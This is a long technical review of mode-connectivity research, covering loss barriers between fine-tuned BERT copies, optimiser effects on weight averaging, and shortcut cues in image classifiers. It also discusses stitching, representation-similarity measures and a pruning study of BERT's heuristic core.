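The best evidence for Kirk's view is a different experiment by Qin and colleagues. They fine-tuned copies of a single model, which Kirk identifies as RoBERTa, from successive points in its pretraining. He reports that copies from later points were more likely to be connected. The model's design, data and objective stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the length of pretraining. The experiment measured performance on MNLI but not HANS, so it supports the claim about connection but not the one about generalisation.

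Kirk also cites an OpenAI paper. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained each reward model, which scores texts by how much people would like them, with three to ten seeds and kept the best, which improved performance. Kirk concludes that the process is quite path-dependent. But picking the best of several runs helps whenever the runs vary at all. With ten runs from a normal distribution, the best is expected to be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, however small the standard deviation is. The practice shows that seeds matter somewhat, but it gives no information about barriers or shortcuts.

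Whether results from BERT extend to the largest models depends on what "converged" means. Kirk counts a single pass through the data as a sign that a model is far from convergence, but BERT, unlike the largest models, went through its 3.3 billion words about 40 times in pretraining. They might all still benefit from more training, but nobody has shown that this property, rather than the size of the model or the amount of text, decides whether fine-tuned copies are connected. Greater size may instead make the copies easier to connect. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) argues that large pretrained models are a promising setting for blending weights because they have so many more weights than a task requires, though it notes that this doesn't guarantee a safe blend of arbitrary fine-tuned models. Only tests on large models can settle whether the BERT results extend to them.

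Kirk's argument also needs a link between whether models are connected and which rules they learn. He cites the BERT clusters and *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, a study of image classifiers, as evidence for it. The BERT clusters support this link only loosely, since HANS-LO accuracy ranges from about 8% to 52% even within the larger cluster. Fine-tuning can therefore be path-dependent in behaviour without any barrier between the runs.

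### Learning rate and optimiser

Kirk added that a very large learning rate can put a fine-tuned model in a different basin, no matter how long it was pretrained. Later experiments confirm that too large a rate is harmful, but a larger rate helps up to that point.

Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, measured how much accuracy a network gains when one averages its weights with those of another run. They found that several settings act through a single quantity, the effective noise scale. For the simplest optimiser with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, it is approximately

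learning rate / (batch size × (1 − momentum)).

Halving the batch size has about the same effect on the noise scale as doubling the learning rate. As the noise scale increased, the gain from averaging rose to a peak and then fell. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, averaging raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for pairs of networks trained at a learning rate of 0.2 and by 0.2 points for pairs trained at 0.01, although the individual networks were about equally accurate.

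The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned CLIP, a pretrained image model, on satellite photographs with three seeds for each learning rate. The gain from averaging was about four times as large at the highest rate as at the lowest. The highest rate also produced the worst single models, so the best averages came from a moderate rate. In a two-layer language model trained on short stories, a larger learning rate and stronger weight decay both made averaging work better. They ran no large-scale tests.

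When Zhang, Theus and colleagues compared the internal features of two runs, a higher learning rate made the features less similar but increased the gain from averaging. Networks that have learned different things can therefore still gain a lot from averaging, and the gain may even depend on those differences.

These results may help explain why the CoLA copies had more pronounced barriers with Hugging Face's training script than with Google's. Both scripts used AdamW, with a peak learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 32. Hugging Face's script had no weight decay, and averaging worked worse with less weight decay in the experiments of Zhang, Theus and colleagues. But Hugging Face's script also ran for longer and had no warm-up (the gradual rise in the learning rate at the start), so the barriers can't be attributed to one setting.

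The choice of optimiser also affects where training ends. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser popular for training language models. In theory, if AdamW with weight decay converges, it reaches a solution in which no single weight exceeds a limit. Muon's limit is on how much a whole weight matrix can stretch its input. The paper constructs a dataset and a network with two hidden neurons for which these limits put the two optimisers' solutions in separate regions. Every continuous path between an AdamW solution and a Muon solution, curved or straight, must pass through a point where the loss is at least 0.5. Networks with enough neurons can avoid this separation.

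They also pretrained small GPT-2-style language models from scratch on five text collections, with five seeds each. They aligned pairs of models trained with the same optimiser, using a version of the trained alignment of Theus and colleagues, and measured the loss barrier on the straight line between them. They then allowed the path one bend and trained its position to lower the loss.

| Text collection | AdamW, straight | AdamW, one bend | Muon, straight | Muon, one bend |
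|---|---|---|---|---|
| enwik8 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Stories | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| BookCorpus | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| One Billion Word | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

The two optimisers give similar barriers, and adding one bend to the path removes most of the barrier in every case. A straight-line barrier of 0.4 between such models therefore shows only that loss rises along the straight path. But these models began from different random weights, so their barrier heights can't be compared with those between fine-tuned copies of BERT.

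Paths with one bend also joined AdamW models to Muon models at low loss. Along one such path, the loss on held-out text stayed between 3.48 and 3.55, while the structure of the weight matrices changed steadily from AdamW's pattern to Muon's. When Zhang, Kim and colleagues tested models trained on Wikipedia text on a collection of stories, the loss did not stay level. Partway along the path, it was lower than linear interpolation between the two ends would predict. On the curved path between BERT copies, the HANS-LO loss instead rose to a peak. In both cases the loss on familiar text was nearly flat, so it did not indicate which way the loss on unfamiliar text would go.

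## Image classifiers trained with planted cues

Juneja and colleagues grouped fine-tuned copies of BERT by the loss between them and then looked for shortcuts that separated the groups. Their result is a correlation because they did not choose which rules the copies learned. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues controlled which image classifiers learned a shortcut by planting it in the training pictures. They then measured the loss between a network that used the shortcut and one that did not.

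### The pictures and the tests

The main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, such as planes and cats. Lubana and colleagues added a box of 3 × 3 pixels to the pictures, in a position that depended on the class, so a network could name the class from the box's position and ignore the object. They call this kind of planted feature a cue.

Two more datasets contained planted cues. In a version of CIFAR-100, the first digit of the class number set the colour of a box in the image and the second digit set its position, so a network needed both colour and position to identify the class from the box. Dominoes joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture of clothing, always pairing each class of photograph with the same class of clothing.

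The researchers trained two standard image networks, VGG-13 and ResNet-18, from scratch and varied the share of pictures that carried the cue. Neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature that predicts the answer, and the cue, a box, is much simpler than an object such as a cat. When the cue agreed closely with the class, the networks relied only on the cue. Networks trained on the original pictures ignored it.

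Because the experimenters control the box and the object separately, they can test a network on four versions of the same pictures. With ten classes, random guessing gives 10% accuracy, so the two kinds of network should score as follows.

| Test pictures | Network that uses only the box | Network that uses only the object |
|---|---|---|
| Box in the right place | High | Normal accuracy |
| No box | About 10% | Normal accuracy |
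| Box in a random place | About 10% | Normal accuracy |
| Box in the right place, random object | High | About 10% |

In the last row, the correct answer is the class that the box stands for.

### When two networks count as similar

To turn these tests into a definition, Lubana and colleagues treat each picture as the product of a list of independent hidden values, z₁ to z_m. One value might stand for the object and another for the position of the box. An intervention sets one of these values to a new number α and leaves the others alone, which gives the picture as it would have looked with, say, the box somewhere else. A network is invariant to interventions on the value zᵢ if

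L(original pictures) = the average, over all settings α, of L(pictures with zᵢ set to α).

A network is invariant to changes in a value if randomising that value doesn't change the loss. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions. A network that uses only the box is invariant to changes of object, but a network that uses only the object is not, so the two are mechanistically dissimilar.

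A network invariant to two interventions separately is also invariant to both together, so researchers can test them one at a time. This is why the hidden values have to be independent. If two interventions could both rotate the object, one might undo the other, and a network sensitive to rotation would seem invariant to the pair.

The definition has two weaknesses. It compares networks only on the interventions that someone has listed, just as HANS compares BERT copies only on three heuristics. It also counts a network as not invariant however small the effect of an intervention is. If randomising the box lowers one network's accuracy by one percentage point and another's by 60, the definition treats the two as alike. Both BERT clusters react to word order to some extent, so if word order were the only intervention on the list, an exact reading would class them as similar despite the barrier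 between them. In practice, Lubana and colleagues judge invariance by comparing accuracies, so they must decide how large a drop matters.

### Straight and curved paths

Lubana and colleagues first looked for paths between a network trained on pictures with boxes and one trained on pictures without them. They found a barrier on the straight line between the two. The barrier remained after they reordered one network's neurons so that their activity matched the other's as closely as possible.

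They also tried curved paths of the form

(1 − t)²A + 2t(1 − t)M + t²B,

where A and B are the two trained networks and t runs from 0 to 1. M is a third set of weights, which pulls the path away from the straight line. Halfway along, the network is one quarter A, half M and one quarter B. To find M, the researchers repeatedly picked random points on the curve, measured the loss there, and adjusted M to lower it. They easily found curves with low loss between the cue users and the other networks, for both types of network and all three datasets.

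The loss stayed low only on the kind of picture used to fit the curve. Randomising the box or the object affected networks at different points on the curve differently, so reliance on the cue changes along the curve even though the loss on the original kind of picture does not.

The barrier on the straight lines is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two networks were trained separately from scratch. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that the midpoint between such networks often has a severe loss barrier. Reordering the neurons is meant to remove this effect, but it can miss a good match. The missing control is a pair of separately trained ResNet-18 networks that both use the box. If reordering connected those two but not a network that uses the box and one that uses the object, the difference in rule would be the likely cause of the barrier.

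In a second experiment, Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned networks trained on pictures with boxes for 100 passes on pictures without boxes. A fine-tuned network inherits the order of its neurons, so a barrier between it and the original is less likely to be due to reordering. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network stayed connected to the original by a straight line, measured on pictures with boxes, and the two reacted similarly to the four tests. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the box.

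The one exception was networks whose first round of training used images where the box always agreed with the class. For these networks, even a small learning rate produced a barrier and a change of rule. Lubana and colleagues explain that they had learned nothing about the objects, so they had no existing rule to fall back on when the boxes disappeared.

The other networks may have kept the shortcut because nothing in the new data contradicted it, rather than because of the barrier. When pictures have no boxes, a box detector has nothing to respond to, so it causes no errors for training to correct. Fine-tuning on pictures with boxes in random places would penalize the shortcut, so it would better test whether a barrier can keep a network from losing the shortcut.

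### Which way the claim runs

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss path joins two trained networks, even after allowing for symmetries such as the order of the neurons, the networks must be mechanistically dissimilar. Any statement of the form "if P, then Q" is equivalent to "if not Q, then not P". The conjecture therefore also means that mechanistically similar networks always have a straight low-loss path between them. It does not mean that networks with such a path between them are similar. It rules out only one of the four possible combinations:

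| | Similar mechanisms | Dissimilar mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Low-loss straight path | Possible | Possible |
| Barrier | Ruled out | Possible |

In *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, Kirk cites the work for the converse of the conjecture, that linear connection between converged vision models implies that they use similar mechanisms. This claim rules out the top right cell instead of the bottom left.

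The converse is false in general, because two models can rely on different features without a loss barrier between them. Suppose every input has two features, x₁ and x₂, and in the training data both always equal the correct answer. Model A outputs x₁ and model B outputs x₂. Their blend outputs αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂, which is also correct for every α, so the loss is zero all along the line between them. But randomising x₁ breaks only A. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception for linear models, though they consider such cases mainly theoretical. It also applies to classifier heads on top of a frozen BERT, which never have a barrier between them even if they rely on different features of the sentence pair.

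Kirk's version has some support, since the connected networks in the fine-tuning experiments did behave alike. But the BERT copies in the larger MNLI cluster differ widely on HANS-LO, even though the gaps between them are mostly small.

The direction matters to anyone who wants to use barriers as a test. Suppose a researcher trusts one copy of a model and trains another. If she finds a barrier between them that no symmetry explains, the conjecture implies that the new copy follows a different rule. If there is no barrier, she can infer nothing from the conjecture, and would need Kirk's version to conclude that the new copy is as trustworthy as the old one, which is probably what she hoped to show.

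Fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa have barriers between them but don't form clusters. If none of those barriers comes from a symmetry, the conjecture implies that any two copies with a barrier between them differ in at least one invariance. RoBERTa's copies would then follow many different rules, whereas BERT's fall into two groups. HANS tests only three heuristics, which is too few to check this.

### What has a proof and what does not

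The abstract of the published version states that the work demonstrates the claim, while the body of the paper calls it a conjecture. Lubana and colleagues do prove a theorem for a simplified case. The network has one hidden layer, and its output is the average of its N neurons, each of which passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero:

f(x) = (1/N) × [max(0, w₁·x) + … + max(0, w_N·x)].

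The data contain several features that each predict the answer perfectly but differ in complexity. A single threshold separates the two answers for the simplest feature, which has complexity 0. For a feature of complexity 4, the answers alternate across five bands, so a network has to learn four boundaries.

1. If two networks with zero loss have a straight zero-loss path between them, each neuron must be switched on for the same inputs in both networks.
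2. A network that uses a simple feature and one that uses a complex feature switch their neurons on for different shares of the inputs, so no reordering of the neurons can make them match.
3. Therefore no straight zero-loss path joins the two networks, whatever the order of their neurons.

Suppose that, for some input, neuron 1 receives +2 in network A and −2 in network B, and neuron 2 receives −2 in A and +2 in B. In both networks the neurons' outputs add up to 2. Halfway along the line between the networks, both neurons receive 0, so the total falls to 0 and the blended network gives the wrong output. In general, as the weights move from A to B, each neuron's output either changes linearly or bends upward where the neuron switches on or off. This network adds every neuron's output with a positive weight, so bends cannot cancel, and the total stays constant only if there are none. If some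 of these weights were negative, as in ordinary networks, bends could cancel and the argument would fail.

The second step is less solid. It assumes that when a network uses a feature of complexity K, a neuron switches on for a fraction 1/(2K) of the inputs. This formula divides by zero at K = 0, the complexity of the simplest feature, which is the one networks prefer to learn.

Even if every step of the proof holds, the theorem shows only that different mechanisms imply a barrier. This supports Kirk's version (for features of unequal complexity) but not the conjecture, which is the converse. Lubana and colleagues nevertheless present the theorem as verifying the conjecture in the simplified setting.

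Proving the conjecture would mean showing that networks with similar mechanisms are joined by a path. The step from matching neurons to a path is easy. If every neuron is on for the same inputs in both networks, each neuron's output changes in a straight line between them, and so does the total. Both networks give the correct answer, so every blend does too. The remaining step is to show that similar mechanisms produce matching neurons. Lubana and colleagues suggest that two networks must match if the same share of their neurons is on for each input, but this isn't enough. Suppose that in network A only neuron 1 is on for the first input and only neuron 2 for the second, while in network B only neuron 1 is on for both. Each network has one neuron on for each input, but no reordering of B's neurons matches A.

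The evidence for the conjecture is therefore experimental, and some of the clearest comes from the small network. Lubana and colleagues trained networks with 512 hidden neurons on 50,000 examples containing features of complexity 0 and 4. When both features predicted the answer, the networks learned only the simple one. Two networks trained from different random starts that both relied on the complex feature had a straight low-loss path between them after their neurons were reordered. A network that used the simple feature and one that used the complex feature had no such path. The experiment includes the control that is missing for ResNet-18, but it covers only one kind of data and a very small network.

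Symmetries can also create a loss barrier between mechanistically similar networks. In a network with two layers and a single weight in each, the output is the input times the product of the two weights. If the correct output equals the input, weights of 1 and 1 give a perfect network, and so do weights of 1,000 and 0.001. The network halfway between them has weights of 500.5 and about 0.5, so its output is about 250 times too large. The two original networks compute the same function, so they are mechanistically similar by any definition, and reordering neurons can't remove the barrier because each layer has only one. According to *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025), barriers of this kind can grow without limit in multi-layer networks, even after reordering.

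Lubana and colleagues state the conjecture in two ways. The main-text version allows for all symmetries of the network's design, but the appendix version allows only for reordering and is false for pairs like the one above. They reply that ordinary training reaches only a tiny fraction of such rescaled networks, so the conjecture concerns only the networks that training finds. This is plausible for image networks such as ResNet-18 but less convincing for transformers, in which Theus and colleagues removed barriers by rotating the internal features after reordering had failed. A researcher who finds a barrier between two transformers trained from scratch would have to check that no such rotation removes it before concluding anything about the models' rules.

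### Moving a network off its cue

If a barrier goes with a change of rule, one might remove a shortcut by deliberately pushing a network across a barrier. Lubana and colleagues tried this with a method they call connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT). It starts from a network that uses the cue and needs a small set of clean pictures without it, as well as pictures that have it. It trains the network to lower the sum of three terms:

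- the ordinary loss on the clean pictures, which teaches the correct answers;
- a barrier term, the average of |1 − L(blend)|, where each blend is a random mixture of the new network and the original, and L is its loss on pictures with the cue;
- an invariance term, which compares the network's average internal features for each class on pictures with the cue and on clean pictures, and adds up the squared differences.

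The barrier term is smallest when the blends have a loss of 1, meaning they give the correct answer a probability of roughly 0.37. Without this target, training could raise the loss forever. The invariance term encourages the network to treat pictures with and without the cue alike.

In the main test, they trained ResNet-18 on 47,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, 60% of which had a box, and then fine-tuned it on 2,500 clean ones. They compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning, with retraining only the last layer, and with LP-FT, which trains the last layer first and then the whole network. The table shows accuracy on the four test sets in percent, averaged over three seeds. A network that ignores the box would score equally in the first three columns and about 10% in the last.

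| Method | No box | Right box | Random box | Right box, random object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.001 | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| LP-FT | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| CBFT | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |
| From scratch on the 2,500 clean pictures | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.7 |

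Ordinary fine-tuning gives the best accuracy on clean pictures but barely reduces reliance on the shortcut. At the lower learning rate, the network predicted the box's class 90.1% of the time when the box and the object disagreed. Testing only on clean pictures would not reveal this. CBFT lowers accuracy on clean pictures by less than two points and removes the reliance on the box almost completely. It also keeps most of what the network had learned, since a network trained only on the 2,500 clean pictures reaches just 47.5%. LP-FT removed the clusters among BERT copies but leaves the shortcut largely in place here, so a method that brings copies closer together does not necessarily improve the rules they learn.

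The results on the other datasets were worse. On CIFAR-100, with a box on 90% of the training pictures, CBFT scored 28.5% without a box, 72.9% with the right box, and 46.0% when the object was random, where guessing would score 1%. LP-FT and the slower version of ordinary fine-tuning scored lower on the random-object test (19.6% and 30.9%), but they were also worse on clean pictures. So CBFT reduced the reliance on the cue on CIFAR-100 but did not remove it.

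Lubana and colleagues also ran the method without one of its terms, which shows how much the barrier contributes. These figures are for training sets in which 80% of the pictures had a cue.

| Dataset | Version | No cue | Right cue | Random cue | Right cue, random object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Full method | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | No barrier term | 71.6 | 89.9 | 66.3 | 23.5 |
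| CIFAR-10 | No invariance term | 69.3 | 64.8 | 68.1 | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Full method | 34.6 | 69.3 | 23.0 | 27.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | No barrier term | 34.6 | 99.9 | 11.3 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | No invariance term | 34.1 | 70.2 | 23.5 | 36.7 |

On CIFAR-10 either term does most of the work alone. On CIFAR-100 the network keeps the shortcut entirely unless the barrier term is there.

On Dominoes, the version without the invariance term scored 71.3% on photographs without clothing, 20.1% when the right clothing was present, and 22.2% when the clothing was random. Any clothing picture seems to have lowered its accuracy. Lubana and colleagues explain that the network had learned to go against the cue, but such a network should recover when the clothing is random, since the cue then usually points to a wrong class. The network trained from scratch on clean Dominoes pictures had a smaller drop, from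 48.5% to 31%, when clothing appeared.

Lubana and colleagues take CBFT's success as further support for the conjecture, because forcing a barrier changed the rule. However, the barrier term also directly penalizes the new network for doing well on pictures with the cue, because it draws the mixing proportion from a wide bell curve centred on one half, and more than a fifth of the blends are at least three-quarters the new network. This penalty would weaken the shortcut even if barriers had nothing to do with rules. Raising the loss only at the new network itself, with no blending, would separate the two effects.

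### Whether the basins are separate minima

Juneja and colleagues describe the BERT clusters as distinct local minima that can trap training. Taken literally, this means that the loss rises somewhere along every path between the clusters. But training isn't restricted to straight lines, and a curved path might avoid the rise.

On the curved path that Juneja and colleagues plotted between two BERT copies, the MNLI loss was almost constant while the HANS-LO loss rose to a peak. Lubana and colleagues found the same pattern with image classifiers, where the loss along a curve was flat on familiar pictures but not on altered ones. In both cases the researchers fitted the path to familiar data only, so nothing kept the loss down on other data.

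Juneja and colleagues concluded optimistically from the peak that training still finds models that do not rely on word overlap, even though the low-loss region contains many that do. But the peak is in the loss, and finding out whether the models' rule changes along the path would require measuring their accuracy.

Theory supports such paths less strongly than the experiments do. Lubana and colleagues derive from earlier theorems that a continuous low-loss path always joins two dissimilar networks if they have enough neurons. One of those theorems starts from the smallest network that fits the data and assumes its solution is unique apart from the order of its neurons, so it hardly allows for two solutions with different rules. Another needs a layer with about two neurons per training example, which would be about 785,000 for MNLI, whereas BERT's widest layers have 3,072.

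The objection is right about the wording, because if the MNLI loss is nearly flat along a path between two copies, they aren't separate minima in the strict sense. The ridge on the straight line then can't be what keeps training in one cluster. But training won't follow a path that someone has to construct by optimising its shape. Di Carlo and colleagues found that rising curvature can confine a network even where the loss is flat.

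The objection also doesn't affect the link between barriers and behaviour, which concerns the copies that training produces and not the routes between them. It affects only the claim that a copy is stuck with its rule. To test that claim, one could take a model from the peak of the curved path, continue training it on MNLI, and track its HANS-LO accuracy. If the model moved back to one of the two clusters, something other than the height of the loss would be separating them. If it stayed where it was, a model could keep a rule that neither cluster has during training, and the two clusters would reflect where training usually starts and the direction it first takes.

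## What differs inside models that follow different heuristics

A loss barrier between two copies of BERT shows that interpolating between their weights raises the loss, but not which parts of the networks are responsible. To find these parts, some researchers have compared, layer by layer, copies that do well on HANS-LO with copies that do badly. Others have removed parts of a single copy to find which ones the shortcut depends on and which ones the better rule depends on.

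### Joining the layers of two copies

The smaller BERT has 12 layers. Each layer updates 768 numbers for every word piece of the input and passes them on. Model stitching cuts two networks at the same depth and feeds the output of one network's early layers into the other's late layers. If the combined network still does the task well, the late layers can use what the other network's early layers compute. Researchers normally train a small connecting layer at the join, because separately trained networks may keep the same information in a different order.

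In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) used identity stitching, which leaves out the connecting layer. They relied on evidence that copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model have their neurons in the same order. From the hundred MNLI copies, they took the ten with the highest HANS-LO accuracy and the ten with the lowest, which gave 45 pairs within each group and 100 across the groups. They stitched each pair at different depths and measured the stitched models' accuracy on MNLI.

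Joining two copies at an early or middle layer barely lowered accuracy, whichever copies were used. Joining a good copy to a bad one lowered accuracy significantly only when more than 75% of the layers (10 or 11 of 12) came from the copy that supplied the early ones. At that depth, joining two copies from the same group still barely lowered accuracy. Brown and colleagues conclude that all the copies build generally useful features in their early layers and come to rely on word overlap or syntax only in the final ones.

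This is plausible, but fine-tuning probably changes the early layers little. If the first nine layers of every copy are still close to pretrained BERT, any two copies can exchange them, whatever rules they follow. Accuracy on MNLI also doesn't show which rule a stitched network uses. Brown and colleagues also ran the stitched networks on HANS-LO and report distinct differences between the groups at the final join, but there one copy supplies nearly the whole network. The join after layer nine would be more informative. If a network with a good copy's first nine layers and a bad copy's last three scored as low on HANS-LO as the bad copy, that would show that the last three layers determine the rule.

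The two groups, which are based on HANS-LO accuracy, also differ from the two clusters, which are based on loss barriers. Brown and colleagues treat the two splits as essentially equivalent, but if the larger cluster's scores follow a bell curve, about three of the ten worst copies belong to it. Stitching the ten worst copies to one another barely hurts performance, so late layers that follow the shortcut may be interchangeable even between copies on opposite sides of a barrier. Stitching copies from the smaller cluster to low-scoring copies from the larger one would test this.

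### Comparing activations

Researchers can also compare activations, the numbers that a layer computes for each input. A common score for this is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Suppose two networks run on the same inputs, and X and Y are tables of one layer's activations in each, with a row for every input and a column for every neuron. After shifting each column so that its mean is zero, the score is

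CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more similar layers. If each layer had only one neuron, CKA would be the square of the correlation between the two neurons. With many neurons, it is high when both layers place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart.

Brown and colleagues computed CKA for the same 190 pairs on about 1,000 MNLI examples. In the early layers, the score did not depend on which groups the copies came from. For the late layers, their main text states that the score between the groups "significantly exceeds" the score within them. By their own definition, this would make a good copy more similar to a bad copy than to another good one. Their appendix states the opposite, that the features of the two groups diverge in the late layers. It also combines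 the scores of each pair into one distance,

√(the sum over all layers of arccos(CKA)²),

which is zero when every layer matches perfectly. Measured this way, the good and bad copies form two distinct clusters. The stitching results also point to divergence, so the sentence in the main text is almost certainly a slip.

They also padded every sentence pair with filler to 512 positions and compared the activations position by position. MNLI pairs are usually far shorter, so most positions contained only filler, which probably makes any difference in how the copies treat the words look smaller.

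Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, had already used the hundred copies to ask whether differences in activations track differences in HANS-LO accuracy. For each layer, they measured how far every other copy's activations on MNLI pairs were from those of the copy with the highest HANS-LO accuracy. They then ranked the copies by that distance and by their difference in HANS-LO accuracy from that copy, and correlated the two rankings.

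They compared CKA with two other measures. The Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after rotating one copy's activations to match the other's as closely as possible. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) finds the directions along which two sets of activations correlate most strongly and takes a weighted average of those correlations. Averaged over the layers, the rank correlation with HANS-LO was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA, though the correlations varied a good deal by layer.

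| Layer | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.361 | 0.425 | 0.405 |
| 4 | 0.506 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| 7 | 0.658 | 0.647 | 0.647 |
| 10 | 0.437 | 0.536 | 0.559 |
| 12 | 0.192 | 0.465 | 0.574 |

All three measures track HANS-LO best around the middle of the network, whereas Brown and colleagues found the difference concentrated near the end. Both results can be right, because a rank correlation ignores the size of the differences. If the activations in layer 7 differ only slightly between copies, but differ more between copies whose HANS-LO scores are further apart, the correlation is high even though stitching the copies together there hardly affects performance. The copies may therefore begin to diverge in the middle layers but differ enough to disrupt a stitched network only in the last ones.

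The CKA correlation in layer 12 is probably low because the largest directions of variation dominate the score. Suppose two layers each have two uncorrelated neurons. The first neuron is identical in both layers and has a variance of 100, while the second has a variance of 1 and is unrelated between the layers. CKA is then 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, even though half the neurons are unrelated. The Procrustes distance is about 1% of its maximum, which is still small but a hundred times CKA's 0.01% shortfall from a perfect match. If a copy's sensitivity to word order lies in a low-variance direction like the second neuron, CKA will miss it.

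Ding and colleagues found this weakness in pretrained BERT. They deleted directions of variation from the last layer, starting with the smallest, and had to remove 97% of them before CKA showed a larger difference than it does between models pretrained with different seeds. By then, the accuracy of a simple sentiment classifier using that layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%.

They conclude that the measures can detect differences on unusual inputs without access to such inputs. This is only partly true, because they used HANS-LO accuracy to choose the reference copy. Without a diagnostic set, neither distances between activations nor gaps in loss would show which copies to trust.

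The method also depends on a shared pretrained model. Ding and colleagues repeated the test with 100 smaller BERTs, which they made by pretraining 10 models with different seeds and fine-tuning each on MNLI with 10 further seeds. The best correlation with accuracy was 0.24 on sentence pairs that test antonyms and 0.12 on pairs that test numbers. For 100 image classifiers trained from scratch, the correlation with accuracy on corrupted photographs was about 0.06.

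Newer measures do better on these tests. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that an adjusted CKA tracks accuracy on corrupted photographs better than plain CKA. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, combine several layers before comparing two networks. They turn each layer's table of similarities between inputs into a random walk over the inputs and multiply the walks together, so two inputs count as close only if a chain of steps through the layers links them. This raised the rank correlation from 0.23 for CKA to 0.41 on antonyms, and from 0.12 to 0.20 on numbers. These correlations are still weak, and Khandait and Gerken acknowledge that no measure performs well in every case.

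### Pruning one copy

Comparing copies shows where they differ but does not explain how a network computes either rule. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) studies subnetworks of a single BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI. The model has 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward layers that process each word separately. A subnetwork keeps some of these 156 parts and replaces the outputs of the rest with their averages over the training data.

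They found subnetworks by pruning the model. They froze its weights and trained an on/off switch for each attention head and feed-forward layer, keeping the pruned network's predictions close to the full model's while a set share of these parts was off. They repeated this with 12 random seeds. Pruning never removed a feed-forward layer, so a subnetwork with half the parts removed kept about 66 heads, and one with 70% removed kept about 35.

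With half the parts removed, all 12 subnetworks came within 3 percentage points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on HANS varied widely. For clauses that follow "if" or "unless", it ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. The full model scored 33.0%, so removing parts improved accuracy on these clauses for some subnetworks. Different subnetworks also did well on different cases: one scored 41.4% on subject-object swaps and 18.0% on the "if" clauses, while another scored 19.5% and 50.2%. The two BERT clusters show a similar trade-off between overlap pairs and constituent pairs, so such a trade-off does not require two separately trained networks.

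With 70% of their parts removed, subnetworks still reached 74% to 76% accuracy on MNLI, but almost all of them failed almost completely on the difficult HANS cases. No subnetwork with more than 30% of its parts removed generalised as well as the full model. A copy therefore needs only a small part of its network for much of what it does on ordinary pairs, but a larger part to follow the better rule.

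### Competing subnetworks or a shared core

One explanation for such results is the competing-subnetworks hypothesis. It holds that a network in training contains several subnetworks, each with its own way of solving the task, and that training eventually favours one of them. Researchers have used it to explain grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and much later suddenly learns a rule that works on new ones.

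Bhaskar and colleagues tested two predictions of the hypothesis that separate subnetworks compete. A pruned subnetwork that follows the shortcut should share few parts with one that generalises, and the network's effective size should fall when the network starts to generalise. They define effective size as the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy on a given test is within 3 points of the full model's. In grokking, effective size falls because a compact general rule replaces many memorised answers.

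Neither prediction held. Nine attention heads appeared in all 24 subnetworks, 12 with half their parts removed and 12 with 70% removed. If pruning had kept heads at random, fewer than 0.0001 heads, on average, would be common to the 12 smaller subnetworks alone. Random pruning is a weak baseline, because any head that MNLI accuracy depends on should survive every time. But the hypothesis requires at least two subnetworks that solve MNLI with separate parts, and the search found none.

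During fine-tuning, MNLI accuracy levelled off early, while accuracy on the difficult HANS cases began to rise much later. As it rose, the effective size on those cases increased steeply, while the effective size on MNLI stayed nearly flat. The same nine heads were already present in the subnetworks just before the model began to generalise. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model first learns a "heuristic core" of simple heads and then generalises by adding heads that use the core's output. Competition could still have occurred before the point in training they examined.

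Four of the nine heads attend to words that appear in both the premise and the hypothesis. Others attend to the previous word, the next word or the marker that separates the sentences. Bhaskar and colleagues removed heads from the full model to see what the nine contribute. The table gives accuracy in percent, and "not entailed" is the correct answer in every HANS column.

| Removed heads | MNLI | Subject-object swap | Extra phrase after the subject | Clause after "if" | Clause after a verb such as "believed" |
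|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| One outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
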